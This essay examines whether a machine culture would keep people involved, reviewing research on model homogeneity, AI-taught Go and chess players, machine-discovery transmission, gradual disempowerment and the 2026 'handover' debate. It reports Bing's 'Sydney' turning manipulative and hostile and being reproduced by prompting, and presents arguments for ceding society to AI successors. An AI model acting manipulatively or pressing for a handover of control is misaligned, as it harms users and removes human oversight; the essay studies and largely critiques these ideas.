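1. People owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, not to individual intelligence, as Amundsen's survival in the Arctic, where the British crews had died, suggests.
2. A machine that is merely more intelligent than people therefore need not be more powerful.
3. Machines could acquire a cumulative culture too, and would then probably surpass people as they are now.
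4. Groups solve problems better when their members think differently, so the machines would gain from having people around.
5. The machines' innovations would spread to people, who would become more capable as well.

Levy expects many readers to reject the second step because of what he calls the Martian intuition, named after *The Martian*, a film about an astronaut who survives alone on Mars through sheer ingenuity. But the astronaut is a trained botanist with NASA's equipment, so even he relies heavily on culture. More processing power also doesn't remove the need to decide what to ignore. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the distance, the weather and endless other factors. A faster machine can consider more of them, but it still needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule may be a bad one.

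The fourth step depends on how disagreement helps a group. Suppose two scientists hold rival theories, and each looks much harder for faults in the other's theory than in their own. Both are biased, but between them they examine both theories thoroughly. If everyone favours the same theory, nobody looks hard for its faults, and the members may talk one another into more extreme versions of it. Levy suggests that a machine designed to be free of bias might lack something that makes groups of people reason well.

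On the fifth step, he points out that innovations have often spread even between hostile human groups. Many innovations are also objects or changes to the surroundings, which people can use even if they can't think as well as the inventor. For example, someone can use a phone with a longer-lasting battery without understanding how the battery works.

One finding that Levy cites counts against this optimism. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, found that imitation is most useful when the environment changes at a moderate rate. If it hardly changes, genes can supply the right behaviour. If it changes very fast, what worked for the teacher no longer works for the pupil, and people do better to invent for themselves. A singularity could therefore make imitation, which Levy thinks explains human success, much less useful. He replies that the internet has made copying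 faster too. This helps when people are waiting for information to reach them, but less when they already have it and need months to understand it.

Levy admits that none of this is decisive. Machines might be intelligent enough to manage without culture, or they might develop a culture that does people more harm than good and leaves them behind. They might also simulate diversity so well that real people add nothing.

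Even if machines valued human disagreement, they might not need many people to supply it. A university that relies on outside examiners has a reason to treat them well, but that reason doesn't extend to everyone in the town they come from. The examiners also don't run the university. Similarly, Levy's argument gives machines a reason to listen to some people, but not a reason to give people a say in what happens.

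### How alike language models are

When Levy wrote, nobody could test whether a society of machines would have too little disagreement. Researchers have since compared the answers of many language models and found them strikingly similar. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers formed two main groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

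People repeat one another too, so Levy's argument needs a comparison between models and people. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. Answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. At the 60 per cent rate, a company that used two models to check each other and investigated only their disagreements would miss 30 of every 50 questions that both got wrong. The more accurate models made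 especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

These findings support Levy's premise for current models, but they give weaker support to his conclusion, because machines may be able to produce more variety without people. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several possible answers, with the probability of each, instead of one answer. This made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Evidently the models already had some of the missing variety, but the usual ways of training and questioning them had hidden it. Machines can also oppose one another, as when a program found the weakness in the Go program KataGo. Levy's concession about simulated diversity therefore looks more serious now than it did in 2016.

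People may meanwhile come to think more alike. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), readers gave higher ratings to stories by writers who could get ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without help. If most people consult the same few models, they will be less useful to a machine as a source of different opinions.

### What Go and chess players have learned from machines

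Levy's hope that machine innovations will spread to people has better evidence, mostly from board games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the best move the program could find. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gives a 52 per cent chance scores 97 if the program's move gives 55 per cent.

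These scores improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and these new moves by about 1.11 points, which almost closed the gap.

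Memorising what the programs do surely helped players, but it can't explain all of their improvement. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the other 60 per cent. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50. In 99 per cent of games, the sequence of moves was new to the records by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. They also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves.

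The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't establish that the new moves caused the better play. It also measures whether players improved, not whether they kept up with the programs, which are still far stronger.

Go players mostly had to work out the programs' ideas for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess. They did this in four steps:

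1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had considered.
2. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger along the better line. Each such pattern was a candidate for a chess concept.
3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves, and kept the concepts it could learn.
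4. They kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. In a position that illustrates one of the remaining concepts, most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to prepare for regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

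Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these results:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
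| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, but one of them solved only one more puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some of them, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that familiar strategies still influenced them after they had learned the concept.

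This is decent evidence that people can learn some ideas from a machine that never studied human games. It doesn't show what share of the machine's ideas they could learn. The researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, and nobody tried to teach the discarded ones to people. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and each spent a lot of time on three or four concepts.

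### Passing a discovery from person to person

A culture also has to keep what it learns. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would preserve a machine's discovery after the machine had gone. The 1,155 participants earned money by choosing ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only then could participants reach the links worth 400. People tend to avoid early losses, so they rarely find this strategy.

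The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen groups contained only people. In the other fifteen, three players in the first generation were machines, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

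In the human-only groups, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. Nine of these fifteen groups still had the strategy in the last generation, while the other six had learned it and then lost it.

Even where the discovery survived, it seems to have faded somewhat. The mixed groups' estimated lead over human-only groups fell from about 405 points just after the machines left to about 229 points three generations later. Both estimates are uncertain, so the true decline could be much smaller or larger. When players described their strategy, only 30 to 50 per cent of those in mixed groups mentioned accepting losses. Some of the rest may have used the strategy without being able to explain it, like people who follow a food taboo without knowing that it protects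 them.

The team also ran a computer simulation to find out when such a transfer works. Machines made a lasting difference only under three conditions:

- The strategy was so hard to discover that people would probably not have found it themselves.
- People could learn it and teach it without too much difficulty.
- Learners could tell who was doing well and copied them. When they copied someone at random, the machines' discovery did not last.

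Whether the strategy survives depends heavily on how easy it is to learn. Suppose each generation has eight people, all of whom watch someone who knows the strategy, and each has a 30 per cent chance of learning it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94 per cent, and the chance that the strategy survives four such generations is about 79 per cent. If each person's chance is 10 per cent, the strategy survives four generations only about 11 per cent of the time.

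Outside games, these conditions often fail. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. But Brinkmann and colleagues note that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins the way AlphaGo's did about Go. Biologists benefit from the predictions but still need the machine to make new ones. People may also be unable to tell which discovery is worth copying. A player in the experiment could see the scores, but a parliament choosing between two machine-written pension plans might have to wait 30 years to learn which was better.

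The experiment also had only one discovery, which people then had four generations to absorb. A fast machine culture would keep producing new discoveries. Machines might help people learn them, as Claude helped shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people wouldn't need to learn everything to remain involved. But the experiments give no reason to think that people could absorb most of what such a culture produced.

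### How culture could stop serving people

People might fall behind in their own culture without any machine trying to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which treats culture as a competition between ideas and customs that need someone to copy them, explains how this could happen:

1. An idea can spread because it helps people, or because it exploits their weaknesses. Spreading well doesn't make it good for them.
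2. Until now, ideas have needed human carriers, which has limited how much harm they could do.
3. AI systems can provide entertainment, advice and even affection cheaply and with endless patience, so people have good reasons to use them. As more people do, those who refuse miss more of what is going on.
4. Machines come to write, choose and read a growing share of the culture. Ideas that machines find easy to process and pass on gain an advantage.
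5. Ideas that harm people can then last longer, and they can change faster than people learn to resist them.

People could lose influence over culture without anyone deciding that they should, and everyone involved may be acting sensibly. A lonely man talks to a chatbot because it answers at three in the morning. A publisher uses AI to translate books that nobody would otherwise have paid to translate.

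People could try to reverse the trend through governments, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. A state that raised most of its money from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

In the mild version of this outcome, human culture could flourish even though most decisions no longer depended on it. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In the severe version, people can no longer understand the culture around them, and it may actively harm them.

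There is little direct evidence so far that machines could leave human culture behind. One early example is "Sydney", a pattern of behavior that spread from one machine to others, partly because machines reproduce it easily. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine began calling itself Sydney in long conversations, and became emotional, manipulative and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so they entered the text that later models learned from. People then found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

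Sahoo (2026) overstates the case in *Memetic Capture* by saying that AI training, rather than people, spread this pattern. Users coaxed the chatbot into the behaviour and found it fascinating, and journalists gave it a large audience. Companies then adjusted their products to suppress it. Sydney is therefore a better example of people and machines shaping a culture together than of machines doing so alone. The companies' response also shows that people could still select against a pattern they disliked.

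Sahoo's workshop paper *Memetic Capture* adds a reason people might fail to object. Machines could replace people as the producers of culture, as the selectors of what others see, and as the friends and teachers with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo considers the last change the most profound. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting, but culture shapes what they want, so a harmful cultural change may feel like a change of taste. He therefore calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing".

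This is a real difficulty, but Sahoo overstates it. People do notice cultural losses. Speakers of dying languages campaign to save them, and parents who grew up without smartphones worry about children who have them. Old books and films also let people compare their values with those of earlier generations, though this is harder if the change is slow or if machines choose which old works people see. Sahoo's claim is also hard to test, because both complaints and the absence of complaints could count as evidence for it.

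Sahoo proposes to measure the problem with an index of human influence. It combines the human share of cultural production, the share of selection that people oversee, the time people spend with one another rather than with AI, and the diversity of AI output. If these four measures were 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 and counted equally, the index would be their average, 0.675. A sharp fall in any part would trigger a review, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would set binding rules for new kinds of AI product before release. The index could reveal an unnoticed trend but not whether the trend was bad, because an hour with an AI tutor lowers it whether or not the hour was well spent. Sahoo accepts that a community might knowingly choose more machine influence, and sees no clean solution to that.

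### Whether large models are a new kind of library or a new participant

Warnings like these assume that AI systems could replace people in culture. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue instead in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that large models are a technology for passing on human culture. They compare them to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which is very useful even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A large model similarly condenses a vast collection of human text and pictures.

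On this view, the important questions are familiar social ones, such as who controls the summary, what it leaves out, and how to divide the money between those who run the system and those whose work went into it. The view also makes sense of the metaphors about time, because a summary of human writing naturally gives the most common answer, and a great many poems describe time as a river.

The comparison with markets is less reassuring than it may seem. Prices respond to people because people do most of the buying and selling. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when machines do much of it, and then even an ordinary social technology could stop responding to people. The two papers can therefore agree about what language models are now but disagree about how dangerous those models might become.

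They differ more over whether models can contribute something that did not come from people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that the strongest AI systems are less alien than researchers once expected, because they learned by imitating human language. Researchers used to worry about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, a distinction language models already make. Leibo and colleagues contrast these models with systems that learn from rewards, which had seemed more likely to develop strange goals.

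But developers now use both methods. They first train a model on human text and then reward it for solving problems, which can teach it things that nobody wrote down. AlphaGo Zero shows how far learning from results can go without human examples. Farrell and his co-authors' description fits a model best at the end of pretraining, when it has learned only from existing material, and less well the more the model learns from its own attempts. Even then, people choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success.

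### Machine successors and the "handover" of society

Some people would welcome a culture that outgrew humanity. Moravec, who saw intelligent machines as humanity's children, argued in *Robot* that people should give them every advantage and bow out once humans can no longer contribute. Parents don't normally find it tragic when their children understand things they cannot. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has similarly argued that people should prepare for a succession to AI instead of resisting it.

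If large models do condense human culture, as Farrell and his co-authors say, Moravec's family comparison becomes more plausible, because the machines would inherit something. But the comparison fails in other ways. Grown-up children usually leave their parents free to run their own lives. Parents can also see whether their children are happy, but nobody knows whether machines have any experiences. If they have none, a universe full of brilliant machines might contain nothing that matters to anyone. Most people have also not chosen to have these children, and a few companies are making that choice for them.

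*Gradual Disempowerment* holds that people would suffer an enormous loss even if their standard of living never fell, because they could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose. Someone could accept this and still think that the machines' achievements outweighed the loss. Moravec cares most about whether what people began will continue, while his critics also care about who takes part in it. More evidence about what machines can do can't settle that disagreement, though evidence about whether they have experiences would affect it.

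In November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only practical know-how and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unlimited self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times as capable as they are. He wanted technology that gives all people more power over their lives, and thought this would require the whole industry to change course.

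Wang relies heavily on the proof. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his view that AI should soon be able to automate AI research, because that research demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer could check every step of the proof, whereas an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for an experiment's results and then argue about what they mean. So the know-how and experiments that Wang lists as the remaining gaps could take longer to supply than he suggests.

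Wang also said little about what should be done. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who pointed out that Wang didn't promise to slow down at Meta or call on governments to intervene. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on the "default path" he criticised. In a later post, Wang said the path was not inevitable. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI. Using computing power this way might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would do little about the danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because serving customers is how AI would come to replace people in culture.

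Soon afterwards, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported a different view at Anthropic, a consensus among some employees that people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured this. He said the case against autocracy also applies to government by AI. In his view, people should not give up governing themselves for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better or faster decisions.

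In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply and confirms that it matches what Amodei has said in public before. But Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for people to stay in charge of superintelligent systems, and he thinks the only good alternative to a handover is not to build them. The article also quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who says that organisations which give more of themselves over to AI have tended to succeed, whatever they originally set out to do.

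Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks letting it do jobs is often desirable, though some should stay with people, either because people enjoy them or because AI would do them too fast for anyone to adjust. The distinction is clear for a single job but less clear as AI takes on more of them, because a society could keep every election and parliament while machines wrote most of what voters read and most of the laws parliaments passed.
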